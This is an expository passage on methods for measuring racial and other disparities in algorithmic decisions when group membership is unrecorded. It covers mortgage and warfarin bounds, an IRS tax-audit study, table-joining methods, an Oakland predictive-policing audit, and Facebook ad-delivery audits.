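The original lender doesn't meet one of the method's conditions. In district 2, the approval rate and group a's share are both exactly 80%, so the two numbers inside the "min" are equal, and a small sampling error can determine which estimate is smaller. The confidence interval's guarantee doesn't cover such ties. Ties are unlikely when the proxy is continuous, but an auditor with only a few large districts should check for near-ties.

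### The mortgage study

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, limited to white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. The primary data were a random sample of 14,903 applications with race removed. The auxiliary data were all of the roughly 15 million applications from which the sample came. The proxies were the applicant's county, income, or both.

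Every range contained the true disparity in approval rates, but the ranges were wide, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for every group and choice of proxy. Sampling error contributed little to the width. County predicted race better than income did, but neither predicted loan approval well. Using both proxies was barely better than using county alone.

The smoothness assumption helped a little when income was the only proxy. It implied that the approval rate for white applicants was higher than the rate for Black applicants or about the same, but the size of that gap remained unclear. It also remained unclear whether white applicants were approved more or less often than Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. Kallus and colleagues set the smoothness limit as strictly as the data allowed, so the assumption could not have narrowed these results further.

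The mortgage records had no surnames, so the study could not test the bounds with BISG's probabilities. It also used county as a proxy, which is much coarser than the census tracts Chen and colleagues used to test weighting and thresholding on mortgage data. With surnames and tracts, the ranges would probably have been narrower.

In another respect the test was easier than a real audit, because both datasets came from the same applications. The bounds were therefore almost certain to contain the true disparity, and the study mainly shows how wide they can be. If the group shares had come from a census and hadn't matched those of the applicants, the true disparity could have fallen outside the bounds.

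### The warfarin study

The second study, of the blood thinner warfarin, produced much narrower ranges. The right dose of warfarin varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues used records of 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the best dose by adjusting it over several weeks. They built an algorithm to predict whether a patient needed a high dose, meaning more than 35 milligrams a week. They then compared the groups' true positive rates, meaning how often the algorithm recommended a high dose to patients who needed one.

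Half of the records served as primary data and the other half as auxiliary data. The proxies were variants of two genes, the patient's current medications, or both.

The genetic data were enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to the others, whatever the unknown links between race and dose. Adding data on medications narrowed the ranges further and showed, at the 95% confidence level, that Black patients had a higher true positive rate than the other two groups combined.

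Even so, the study's results did not establish whether Black patients did better or worse than white patients. The two results are compatible because the comparison with everyone else includes Asian patients, whose rate was low.

The ranges were narrow because the genes are strongly associated with race, affect the dose a patient needs, and were inputs to the algorithm. A lender's auditor, with only surnames and addresses, has no comparable data.

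### Are the ranges too wide to use?

The mortgage study did not test the bounds using surnames, but Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) did so in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*. They trained models to predict whether people in six southern states had voted in 2016, then compared the predictions for Black voters with those for everyone else. The voters' race was on file, but for the test they estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. They applied the bounds to 150,000 voters in each state.

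The bounds always contained the true disparity, whether in demographic disparity, true positive rates or false positive rates. But they consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points, and sampling error contributed little to this width. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that such bounds are of limited use even for finding the direction of a disparity. Their own method, which requires knowing the race of 1% of the voters, gave ranges on average 3.8 times narrower.

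They also tried a version of the bounds that Kallus and colleagues had proposed for auxiliary data that cover the whole population. These bounds rarely contained the true demographic disparity, although a similar version had worked in the mortgage study. Correct bounds must contain the true disparity if the probabilities are right, so the failure points to errors in the estimated probabilities or in how they applied the method. An auditor therefore can't assume that a range contains the true disparity just because it is wide.

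Kallus and colleagues expected the objection that the ranges are too wide. They reply that a wide range is "an important warning about drawing any conclusions from highly flawed data". They add that auditors can use the ranges to judge whether a better proxy would be worth paying for.

The reply is a convincing argument against relying on a single figure. In the North Carolina test by McCartan and colleagues, weighting was off by 30 points, so errors as large as these ranges allow do happen. The reply is less convincing if the auditor has to decide which lenders to investigate. If almost every lender's range runs from well below zero to well above it, the auditor can't use the ranges to tell which lenders need a closer look. A lender might also present a range that includes zero as evidence of equal treatment, even though the same data are just as compatible with a large disparity.

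The range is more useful if the auditor also works out what would have to be true for the disparity to take particular values. The original lender would have a disparity of +70 points only if it approved everyone in group a and refused everyone from group b in district 2. The disparity would be zero only if group b's approval rate in district 1 were at least 31 points higher than group a's, for example 56% against 25%. That could happen, perhaps because of a loan scheme aimed at group b, but the lender should be able to explain it. If it can't, the auditor has grounds to ask for more data, even though the range includes zero.

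## Narrowing the range with a few known cases

An auditor who can find out which group some applicants belong to can often greatly narrow the lender's range of −10 to +70 points. These applicants form a labelled subset of the primary data. A company might get one by surveying its customers or matching them to a voter file that records race. Elzayn and colleagues use the labelled subset to check whether the true disparity lies between two estimates that an auditor can compute without it, which for the lender are 18 and 50 points.

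### Two estimates from the same probabilities

Let p be an applicant's probability of belonging to group a, which is 0.2 in district 1 and 0.8 in district 2. The weighted estimate, which counts each applicant partly towards each group, is still 18 points. The regression-slope estimate fits a straight line to the decisions and measures how steeply approval rises with p:

Σ (Ŷ − mean Ŷ)(p − mean p) / Σ (p − mean p)²

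Between district 1 and district 2, p rises by 0.6 and the approval rate rises by 30 points, so the slope is 30/0.6, or 50 points. Extending the line in both directions gives a predicted approval rate of 90% for someone certain to be in group a and 40% for someone certain to be in group b.

The two estimates rest on opposite assumptions about why approval rates differ between districts. Weighting is right if an applicant's chance of approval depends only on district, and the slope is right if it depends only on group. Often both matter, in which case the true value lies between the two estimates.

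### Why the truth can lie in between

Elzayn and colleagues prove that, with correct probabilities and a very large sample,

Weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Ŷ, 1{A = a} | p)] / Var(1{A = a})

Slope estimate = D + E[Cov(Ŷ, p | A)] / Var(p)

where D is the true disparity and Var is the variance. The covariance in the upper line is positive if group a does better among applicants with the same p. For the lender, that means applicants from the same district, so call it the same-district covariance. The covariance in the lower line is positive if, among members of the same group, those with a higher p do better. Call it the same-group covariance.

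In the case where group a's approval rate is 25 points higher than group b's in each district, the same-district covariance is positive, and weighting gives a disparity of 18 points when the true disparity is 34. From district 1 to district 2, the approval rate rises from 70% to 85% for group a and from 45% to 60% for group b, so the same-group covariance is also positive, at 0.0144. Dividing that by 0.09, the variance of p, gives 0.16, so the slope overstates the true disparity by 16 points.

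The slope formula comes from splitting the overall covariance between approval and p, here 0.045, into two parts. The first comes from the difference between the groups and always equals D × Var(p), or 0.34 × 0.09 = 0.0306. The second, 0.0144, comes from differences within the groups. If the second part were zero, dividing the overall covariance by Var(p) would give exactly D.

When both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is a minimum and the slope is a maximum. When both are negative, the weighted estimate is the maximum and the slope is the minimum. The next table shows four lenders that would look identical in the district data.

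| Approval rates within each district | True disparity | Same-district covariance | Same-group covariance | Between 18 and 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a's is 25 points higher | 34 points | Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Equal | 18 points | Zero | Positive | Yes, just |
| Group b's is 25 points higher | 2 points | Negative | Positive | No |
| Group a's is 60 points higher | 56 points | Positive | Negative | No |

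In the last case, each group's approval rate is slightly lower in district 2 than in district 1. District 2 has the higher overall approval rate only because most of its applicants belong to group a.

The distance between the estimates depends on how well the proxy predicts group membership. The weighted estimate equals the slope multiplied by Var(p) / Var(1{A = a}), which is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36, for the lender. If the districts were split 95% to 5%, this ratio would be 0.81 and the range would be 27 to 33 points, or 20 to 40 without the sign condition. If they were split 60% to 40%, the range would be 6 to 150 points, with a useless upper limit.

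### Checking the signs

The lender's file and the census can't reveal the sign of either covariance, but a labelled subset can. Suppose the auditor learns the group of 100 randomly chosen applicants from each district:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 14 of 20 approved (70%) | 36 of 80 approved (45%) |
| District 2 | 68 of 80 approved (85%) | 12 of 20 approved (60%) |

In each row, group a has a higher approval rate than group b, so the same-district covariance is positive. The same-group covariance is also positive, because the approval rate in each column is higher in district 2, where p is higher.

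With so few people, either pattern could be due to chance. The average gap is 25 points across the rows and 15 points down the columns, each with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, so the gap down the columns might be zero or slightly negative. Since each limit depends on only one covariance, the auditor can be confident that the disparity is at least 18 points but less confident that it is at most 50.

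Real proxies such as names produce thousands of different probabilities, so auditors sort people into bands of similar probability and compare the groups within each band. Elzayn and colleagues also account for sampling error by computing a confidence interval for each estimate and reporting the outer ends.

The method also needs the probabilities to be calibrated, and the auditor can use the labelled subset to correct them if they are not. A simple way is to regress actual membership on p in that subset, then replace every p with the regression's prediction.

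### The voter and COMPAS experiments

Elzayn and colleagues ran their test on voters in six states. In each state, they used the recorded race of 1,500 people to check the signs, and computed the two estimates on all 150,000. The models they audited predicted turnout from seven details, including age, gender, household income and home value.

Allowing for sampling error, the resulting bounds always contained the true disparity. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than the assumption-free bounds, and up to 5.5 times narrower. They also almost always showed which group had the higher rate, and the exceptions were due to sampling error.

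The other experiment used records from COMPAS, a tool that US judges and parole officers use to predict whether someone will reoffend. The researchers trained a model to predict reoffending within two years, partly from the COMPAS scores, and tested it on 1,226 people. They estimated race from names and checked the signs using the recorded race of half the group (613 people). On average, the bounds were 1.69 times narrower than the assumption-free ones, and at best they were 2.04 times narrower.

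### Why not just count the labelled people?

Both experiments compared the new bounds with bounds that use no labels. An auditor with a random labelled subset could more simply compare the groups' approval rates within that subset.

Suppose the lender had 150,000 applicants and the auditor knew which group each of 1,500 randomly chosen applicants belonged to, with half from each group. The direct estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If the true disparity were 34 points, the estimate would typically give a range of about 29 to 39, much narrower than the bounds of 18 to 50. Knowing the group of more applicants would narrow this range further but would not change the bounds.

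Even the 200 labelled applicants in the table give a narrower range than the bounds. Their approval rates are 82% and 48%, a disparity of 34 points with a margin of about 12. Using the labels to correct the weighted estimate reduces the margin slightly, to about 10 points. The average gap within districts is 25 points, so the corrected estimate is 18 + 0.64 × 25 = 34 points. Measuring the size of this gap is more informative than checking only its sign.

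The same objection applies to the voter experiment. Its bounds were 3.8 times narrower than the assumption-free range of about 100 points, but they were still about 26 points wide. If a quarter of the 1,500 labelled voters were Black, a direct estimate of demographic disparity from them would have had a margin of error of at most 6 points either way. Half of the people in the COMPAS experiment were labelled, so the auditor had even less need for a proxy.

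Elzayn and colleagues tested the labelled subset alone on a different task, training a model whose disparity stays below a chosen limit. On Florida's voters, their method met the limit in all 12 experiments, and the labelled subset alone met it in none. In the most complex of their simulations, with 50 input variables, even 10,000 labelled people weren't enough to meet the limit. But training a model means estimating many quantities at once, while an auditor needs only the difference between two rates.

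The bounds are more valuable when the labelled people aren't a random sample. Suppose the auditor knows the group of only those applicants who already have a mortgage with the lender. Within each district, group a's approval rate is 10 points higher than group b's among these customers and 25 points higher among all applicants. If the customers are otherwise typical, a direct estimate from them gives a disparity of about 24 points instead of the true 34. The bounds of 18 to 50 points still contain the true figure because they use the labels only for the signs. The signs can also differ between the labelled people and everyone else, but it takes a larger difference to change a sign than to bias a direct estimate.

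Small groups also make direct estimates imprecise. If group b were 2% of applicants, a random sample of 1,500 would include about 30 of its members, and the margin of error would be about 18 points. Rare decisions cause a similar problem, since a sample may contain hardly any of them.

With very few labels, the direct estimate for the original lender is less precise than the bounds. At 100 labelled applicants, its interval is about 35 points wide, compared with 32 for the bounds. But 100 applicants are too few to confirm both signs, so the auditor would need another reason to expect them, such as labelled data from a similar lender.

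### Race and tax audits in the United States

In the largest application of the method, decisions were rare and labels were non-random. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, and tax returns are confidential. In 2021 an executive order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity, and Treasury economists began working with researchers at Stanford on anonymised returns, according to Stanford HAI (2023), the university's AI institute.

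The resulting study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), covered about 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS audited about 780,000 of them, or 0.53%, so a random sample of 1,500 taxpayers would have included about eight who were audited. The study introduced the two-estimate method for demographic disparity, which the voter and COMPAS paper extended to other measures.

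The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. To build a subset labelled by race, Treasury staff matched tax records to North Carolina's voter file by name and address. They found unique matches for 47%, which gave them self-reported race for about 2.5 million taxpayers. These people were all registered voters in one state, so the researchers couldn't use their audit rates as national rates.

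There were reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried taxpayers who claim credits for children may face more scrutiny over where the children live. Names and addresses only partly capture these differences, so Black taxpayers could have a higher audit rate than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. Some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names are worse off on average. Since audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range, audits could increase with the estimated probability even among Black taxpayers.

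The North Carolina data confirmed that both covariances were positive. Results this strong would occur less than 1% of the time if either covariance were zero or negative. Both remained positive when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country, and voter files from six other states gave similar results.

The weighted estimate put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a disparity of 0.81 percentage points. The slope estimate put the disparity at 1.34 points. These estimates imply that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The assumption-free bounds could not show which group had the higher rate.

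Sampling error was only about a hundredth of a point, so the result depends on the signs and the probabilities. The conclusion was largely unchanged with neighbourhood alone as the proxy, or with probabilities recalibrated on the North Carolina data. A separate working paper also found a disparity in a national sample of people in certain tax-subsidised apartments, where residents' race was on record.

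An auditor who checks the covariance signs for the whole population can't assume that they hold for each subgroup. In the study, the researchers couldn't confirm the sign of one covariance for people who didn't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The disparity estimates for this subgroup were 0.10 and 0.18 points. In the North Carolina data, where race was known, the subgroup's true disparity was slightly above the slope estimate.

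### What drove the disparity

Most of the gap arose among EITC claimants. Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, a difference of about 2 to 3 percentage points. By one calculation, that difference accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall disparity, although other ways of dividing the disparity give shares from 32% to 83%. About a fifth of the disparity arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and claimants are audited more often.

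Deliberate unequal treatment was an unlikely cause of the disparity, because software selected most of the audited EITC returns and didn't use race as an input. Underreporting alone didn't explain the disparity either, since Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 IRS research audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. These audits showed errors on all kinds of returns, including kinds the IRS would not normally have selected. The researchers simulated different ways of ranking EITC returns while keeping the total number of audits the same. The table gives weighted estimates of the audit rates.

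| How returns are selected | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all taxes | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all taxes | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the disparity depended on what the software was looking for. The main IRS system looked for overclaimed credits, which often come from claiming a child who doesn't meet the rules. Black claimants made that mistake more often. The largest underreporting of tax came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

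The actual disparity was larger than it would have been if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, so the choice of target explains only part of it. Uneven data may be one reason, since birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack the father's identity, which makes it harder to confirm that a child qualifies.

Changing the target would make audits more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, which the IRS mostly audits by mail. The researchers estimated that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would have to do fewer audits with the same staff.

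### What the IRS did next

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates. He added that the IRS used estimates of race only to study past audits and would never use them to select taxpayers for audit. In September the IRS (2023) said its internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer audits by mail of certain credits, including the EITC. It had already changed how its software used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting returns.

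It is much less clear whether the disparity has shrunk. According to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*, Congress's watchdog found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules in its main selection system. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the number of EITC audits had fallen. But the IRS had no results yet from its efforts to reduce racial disparities, and TIGTA recommended that it define how it would measure the success of those efforts.

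Fewer audits would shrink the disparity in percentage points without necessarily making selection fairer. If the IRS halved its EITC audits but selected returns the same way, the audit rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants. The gap would halve, but Black claimants would still be audited almost three times as often.

The agency has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still fall mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. That pattern is by income, so anyone auditing the algorithm would have to repeat the race estimates to learn whether the racial disparity has changed.

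### When the auditor knows only how often labels are wrong

An auditor may have no labelled applicants but still have a reliable test of how often a proxy puts people in the wrong group. In 2023, Bharti, Yi and Sulam showed in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* how to turn those error rates into a limit on the true positive rate disparity. The same method works for false positive rates, the rates of favourable decisions among people who don't qualify.

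Suppose 600 of the lender's 1,000 applicants would repay, and a predictor labels 300 of those 600 as group a and the other 300 as group b. The lender approved 270 of those labelled a and 240 of those labelled b, so the apparent disparity is 10 percentage points. In tests elsewhere, the predictor wrongly labelled 10 of every 1,000 people as group a and another 10 as group b.

The disparity is largest if all 20 errors are among the creditworthy applicants and all of them make it look smaller than it is. In that case, 10 refused applicants labelled a really belong to group b, and 10 approved applicants labelled b really belong to group a. The true approval rates are then 280/300 for group a and 230/300 for group b, a disparity of 16.7 points. If the errors make the disparity look larger than it is, the true disparity could be as low as 3.3 points.

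This calculation works only if the possible errors under each label outnumber neither the approved nor the refused creditworthy applicants with that label. The auditor can check this condition directly, unlike conditional independence.

Bharti and colleagues tried the method on a model that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays. A second model predicted each patient's sex from the image and was wrong 2.3% of the time. Without using the patients' recorded sex, they could show that the true positive rates for men and women differed by at most about 10 points. Adjusting the diagnostic model to reduce the worst case lowered that limit to 6 points.

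The condition failed in another test, which used census data from California to predict who had public health insurance. The model had so few false positives that the errors in predicting sex could have outnumbered them, so the method gave no limit on the disparity in false positive rates.

Predicting race is usually much harder than predicting sex from an X-ray. If the auditor labels everyone in the lender's district 2 as group a, 100 of those labels are wrong, but the lender refused only 40 creditworthy applicants there. The condition fails, so the auditor has to return to the wider bounds or find some applicants whose group is on record.

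## Testing a system you can query with a population built from public tables

The estimates and ranges so far start from real decisions. An auditor who can't get those may still be able to query the system, for example by submitting invented applications through a lender's online form. A group's approval rate is the average of the system's outputs over the group's members. To calculate it, the auditor also needs to know how common each combination of inputs is in the group, which no single public table is likely to show.

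### The lender's tables again

Suppose the lender's system approves everyone with high savings and refuses everyone else. A few queries would reveal this rule. The auditor also has two tables, neither of which shows savings by group. One, from the lender or a survey of household finances, shows that 50% of applicants in district 1 and 80% in district 2 have high savings. The other is the census table of group by district.

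This is the same problem as before, with "high savings" in place of "approved". If savings are unrelated to group within each district, the disparity is 18 points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.76. Without that assumption, the disparity can be anywhere from −10 to +70 points and the ratio from 0.30 to 1.17. More queries won't narrow the range, because the auditor already knows the rule and is unsure only about the applicants.

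Queries are more useful when the output depends less on the input the census lacks. Suppose the system instead gives applicants with high savings a 90% chance of approval and everyone else a 40% chance. The two chances differ by 50 points, so every possible disparity is half as large as before, and the range shrinks to between −5 and +35 points. An auditor who saw only the approval rates in each district, 65% and 80%, would get a range of −25 to +55 points.

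### Joining two tables with an assumption

The simplest way to join the tables is to assume conditional independence. In their bank example, Ramineni and colleagues use it to join a table of savings by occupation to a census table of occupation by ethnicity. They call one version of the assumption marginal preservation, because it leaves one of the tables exactly as it was:

P(savings, occupation, ethnicity) = P_census(occupation, ethnicity) × P_bank(savings | occupation)

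The published formula misprints the last factor as the bank's figure for ethnicity within each occupation, which the bank doesn't have.

The auditor can preserve either table, and the choice matters if the tables disagree about the shared variable. In an earlier example, nine-tenths of residents lived in district 1 but only half of the applicants did. Preserving the lender's table gives a disparity of 18 points, which is the figure for the lender's applicants. Preserving the census table gives 8.4 points, which is what the disparity would be if all the residents applied. *Constructing Complete Datasets for Fairness Testing*, a companion paper by Ramineni and colleagues, adds a version that averages the two tables' figures for the shared variable. Here that gives 16 points, which doesn't describe any actual population.

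Both papers also try an assumption called latent naive Bayes. It supposes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden types, and that all the variables are independent among people of the same type:

P(savings, district, group) = Σ P(z) × P(savings | z) × P(district | z) × P(group | z)

where z is the type. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess about the types. It works out how likely each person in either table is to belong to each type, uses those probabilities to update the description of the types, and repeats the two steps until the figures settle.

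Two tables may not be enough to determine the types. With two types, the model fits both of the lender's tables exactly if the types are the districts, which gives a disparity of 18 points. It fits just as well if the types are the groups, with high savings for 90% of group a and 40% of group b, which gives a disparity of 50 points. It can also fit with any disparity in between, so the result depends on where the fitting algorithm starts. The 18- and 50-point disparities match the weighted and slope estimates from the previous section because they rest on the same two assumptions.

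### Listing every population that fits

Ramineni and colleagues also try a method without such assumptions, which lists populations that fit both tables. With three yes-or-no variables, a population consists of eight shares, and the tables leave only two free to vary. For the lender, these could be the numbers of people in group a with high savings, which range from 0 to 100 in district 1 and from 300 to 400 in district 2. The method tries 100 values of each, calculates the disparity for all 10,000 resulting populations, and reports the lowest, the highest and the average.

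The lowest and highest values match the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The average is a new kind of estimate, which is 30 points for the lender. In district 2, anywhere from none to all of group b's 100 applicants could have high savings, so on average half of them do. For group a, the share could be from 75% to 100%, so the average is 87.5%. Averaging has created a gap of 37.5 points between two groups in the same district, purely because one group is smaller. Treating all the listed populations as equally likely is also an assumption, and it is harder to justify than conditional independence.

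Anyone who implements the method should correct the lower limits printed in the paper's appendix. The formula for the smallest possible number of high savers in one group should subtract the size of the other group. The printed version subtracts 1, which represents the whole population, so the limit is always zero. For the lender, district 2 could then have no high savers in group a, which would leave 400 high savers among the 100 members of group b. The disparity would range from −130 points, which is impossible, to +70. The simulations kept an average of 5,951 populations out of a maximum of 10,000, which suggests that the code discards impossible ones.

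Listing the populations quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With two internal variables, one shared variable and two external ones, 18 shares are free to vary, and the same grid would contain 10³⁶ populations. An auditor who wants only the bounds can find the lowest and highest disparities directly with a linear programme of the kind Kallus and colleagues use.

### What 25,000 simulated audits show

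To test the average, Ramineni and colleagues generated 1,000 random populations with three yes-or-no variables, along with random systems to audit. They paired each population with 25 versions of the two tables, one that matched the population exactly and 24 that they distorted to imitate mismatched data. They left out cases with a disparate impact ratio above 5.

| | Demographic disparity | Disparate impact ratio |
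|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the average | −0.002 | −0.010 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.151 | 0.410 |
| Average width of the range | 0.569 | 1.828 |

If the random populations favour each group equally often, as they do when drawn in the usual way, errors in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. An auditor who ignored the data and always reported a disparity of zero would then have a mean error close to zero, so the paper's small mean error is weak evidence for its claim that the average is a "reasonably accurate approximation" in most cases.

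The standard deviation, 0.151, is more informative. An error of 15 percentage points is not unusual, and the lender's disparity is only 18 points on the weighted estimate. For the disparate impact ratio, an error of one standard deviation could turn a true value of 0.8 into an estimate of 0.4 or 1.2.

Cancellation could also explain why the mean error for demographic disparity stayed below 0.003 no matter how badly the two tables matched. Ramineni and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works well with mismatched data, but the mean error can stay near zero while individual estimates get worse.

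Every range in the simulations contained the true value, even with mismatched tables, but an auditor can't count on this. Suppose the census put group b at 95% of district 1 and 5% of district 2, when the true shares among applicants were 80% and 20%. The lender's range would be 20 to 40 points, but its true disparity would be 18 if it treated applicants from the same district alike. The ranges in the simulations were 57 points wide on average, which left much more room for error.

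### Tests on real records

Both papers used three well-known datasets that include protected attributes. Adult has census records, including income, for 45,222 people, COMPAS covers 5,278 defendants, and German Credit covers 1,000 borrowers. The researchers split each dataset into an internal table without protected attributes and an external table with them. They trained a simple model on the internal table, then checked how well the joined tables reproduced the model's true disparity.

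For the listing method, each dataset was reduced to three yes-or-no variables. In Adult, the model used capital gains and marital status, and the external table gave marital status and sex. The true disparity fell within the method's range for all three datasets. For Adult, the whole range of disparate impact ratios was below 0.8, so an auditor could have reported, without assuming conditional independence, that the model fell short of the four-fifths threshold. The range was probably informative because marital status was one of the model's two inputs and differed greatly between men and women in the data.

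For the independence assumptions, the companion paper kept all the variables. It combined three versions of the assumption with six ways of splitting the data to create 18 synthetic datasets, which are lists of invented people drawn from the joined tables. Some audited companies also release synthetic data, but they base it on their own full records. The next table compares these datasets' errors in the disparate impact ratio with those from a baseline that treats all the variables as unrelated.

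| Dataset and attribute | Error across six synthetic datasets | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.002 to 0.162 | 0.669 |
| Adult, race | 0.063 to 0.144 | 0.390 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000 to 0.057 | 0.211 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016 to 0.079 | 0.138 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015 to 0.068 | 0.024 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170 to 0.218 | 0.195 |

The method clearly beat the baseline on Adult and COMPAS. On German Credit it was often no better, although Ramineni and colleagues write that it outperformed the baselines for age. The later paper reports errors of 0.178 and 0.190 for sex in German Credit, but the companion paper reports the same figures for age, so the label is probably wrong.

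The best result, an error of 0.000 for race in COMPAS, came from joining the tables on the defendant's risk score. Censuses don't record risk scores, so an auditor with public data would have to join the tables on a less informative variable. The Adult tables were joined on marital status or family relationship, which censuses do record. The error in the ratio for sex in Adult depended heavily on the assumption. With marital status, it was 0.047 under marginal preservation and 0.162 under latent naive Bayes. The larger error is enough to make a ratio of 0.7 look like 0.86.

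High realism scores don't guarantee an accurate disparity, because a disparity depends on the links between variables, which these scores don't measure. The companion paper reports that the distribution of each variable in the synthetic data closely matched the real one, with average scores of 0.966 to 0.991 out of 1. The baseline ignores every link between variables, yet it scored 0.979 on COMPAS and 0.965 on German Credit.

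Real audits would be harder than these tests. The internal and external tables came from the same records, so they described the same population. In the three-variable tests, the external table also covered one of the system's two inputs. A credit model may use dozens of inputs, and the census covers only a few of them, so much more would depend on how the missing inputs relate to the protected attribute. The tests also compared only two groups at a time.

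### Predictive policing in Oakland

Public data work much better when the system's output depends only on something the census covers, such as location. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested an algorithm for deciding where police should patrol. PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of such software, had published the algorithm, so Lum and Isaac could run it without the company's help.

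The algorithm divides a city into grid squares and predicts each square's crime rate for the next day from past police records. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the formula for a square's predicted rate on day t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate of recorded crime, and the sum runs over past crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω. The software flags the squares with the highest predictions for extra patrols.

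Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. They used a synthetic population, built from census data, to see who lived in the flagged squares. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

This part of the audit needs no assumption about how the algorithm treats neighbours, because everyone in a square gets the same result. If the software sent patrols only to district 1 from the lender example, the patrols would cover 80% of group b and 20% of group a. These figures count the people who live under extra patrols, not the people the police stop.

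Lum and Isaac needed a source other than police records to judge whether the extra patrols matched actual drug crime, so they combined the synthetic population with a national health survey on drug use. Estimated use was about the same across racial groups and fairly even across the city. But drug arrests were concentrated around two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

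This comparison depends on more assumptions. National patterns of drug use have to hold in Oakland, and people have to commit drug offences near where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues. That makes residence a reasonable guide to where drug offences happen, but street dealing could still be concentrated in the areas with the most arrests.

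Critics also pointed out that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. The researchers had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered a comparison that didn't come from the police. Their result shows what the algorithm does with one kind of biased record, but doesn't measure the disparity in any city that used it.

Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation that didn't depend on the estimates of drug use. They assumed that extra patrols would lead police to discover 20% more crime in the flagged squares, then fed those crimes back into the algorithm. Its predictions for those squares rose further and further above its predictions for the rest of the city.

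The news organisation The Markup noted that the Oakland study involved no actual predictions by the company. Its own investigation, *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), looked at where the software had recommended patrols in real cities. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the recommended neighbourhoods had three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. That supports the Oakland result on who lives under extra patrols, but figures on residents alone can't show whether the patrols followed real differences in crime.

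### Sending ads to registered voters

Auditors of advertising platforms can use real people as their test population. On Facebook, an advertiser can upload a list of names and addresses, which the platform matches to its users. An algorithm then selects which of those users see the ad. The auditor doesn't need to know the algorithm's inputs, because the platform already has them. The auditor only needs a list of people whose demographic group is known, which a few states' voter files provide.

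Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it does report their region. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) therefore targeted ads at white voters from some regions of North Carolina and Black voters from others, so that each viewer's region revealed their race. Suppose an auditor's list has 10,000 white voters from the west of a state and 10,000 Black voters from the east. If the platform reports 600 viewers in the west and 400 in the east, 40% of the viewers were Black.

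That 40% doesn't prove the algorithm is biased. White voters may have been online more that day, or other advertisers may have bid more for Black users. Auditors therefore run two ads, such as ads for two different jobs, at the same time with the same list and compare the results. If 40% of one ad's viewers were Black and 55% of the other's were, differences in who was online can't explain the 15-point gap, because they affect both ads.

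The method is cheap. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) tested ads for colleges, including for-profit ones, for a few hundred dollars. Auditors can measure some disparities without showing an ad to anyone. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes uploading lists of voters, each limited to a single race, and using Facebook's planning tool to estimate how many people on each list an ad could reach through each of about 19,000 interests. An interest that reaches many more people on one list than on another can serve as a proxy for race.

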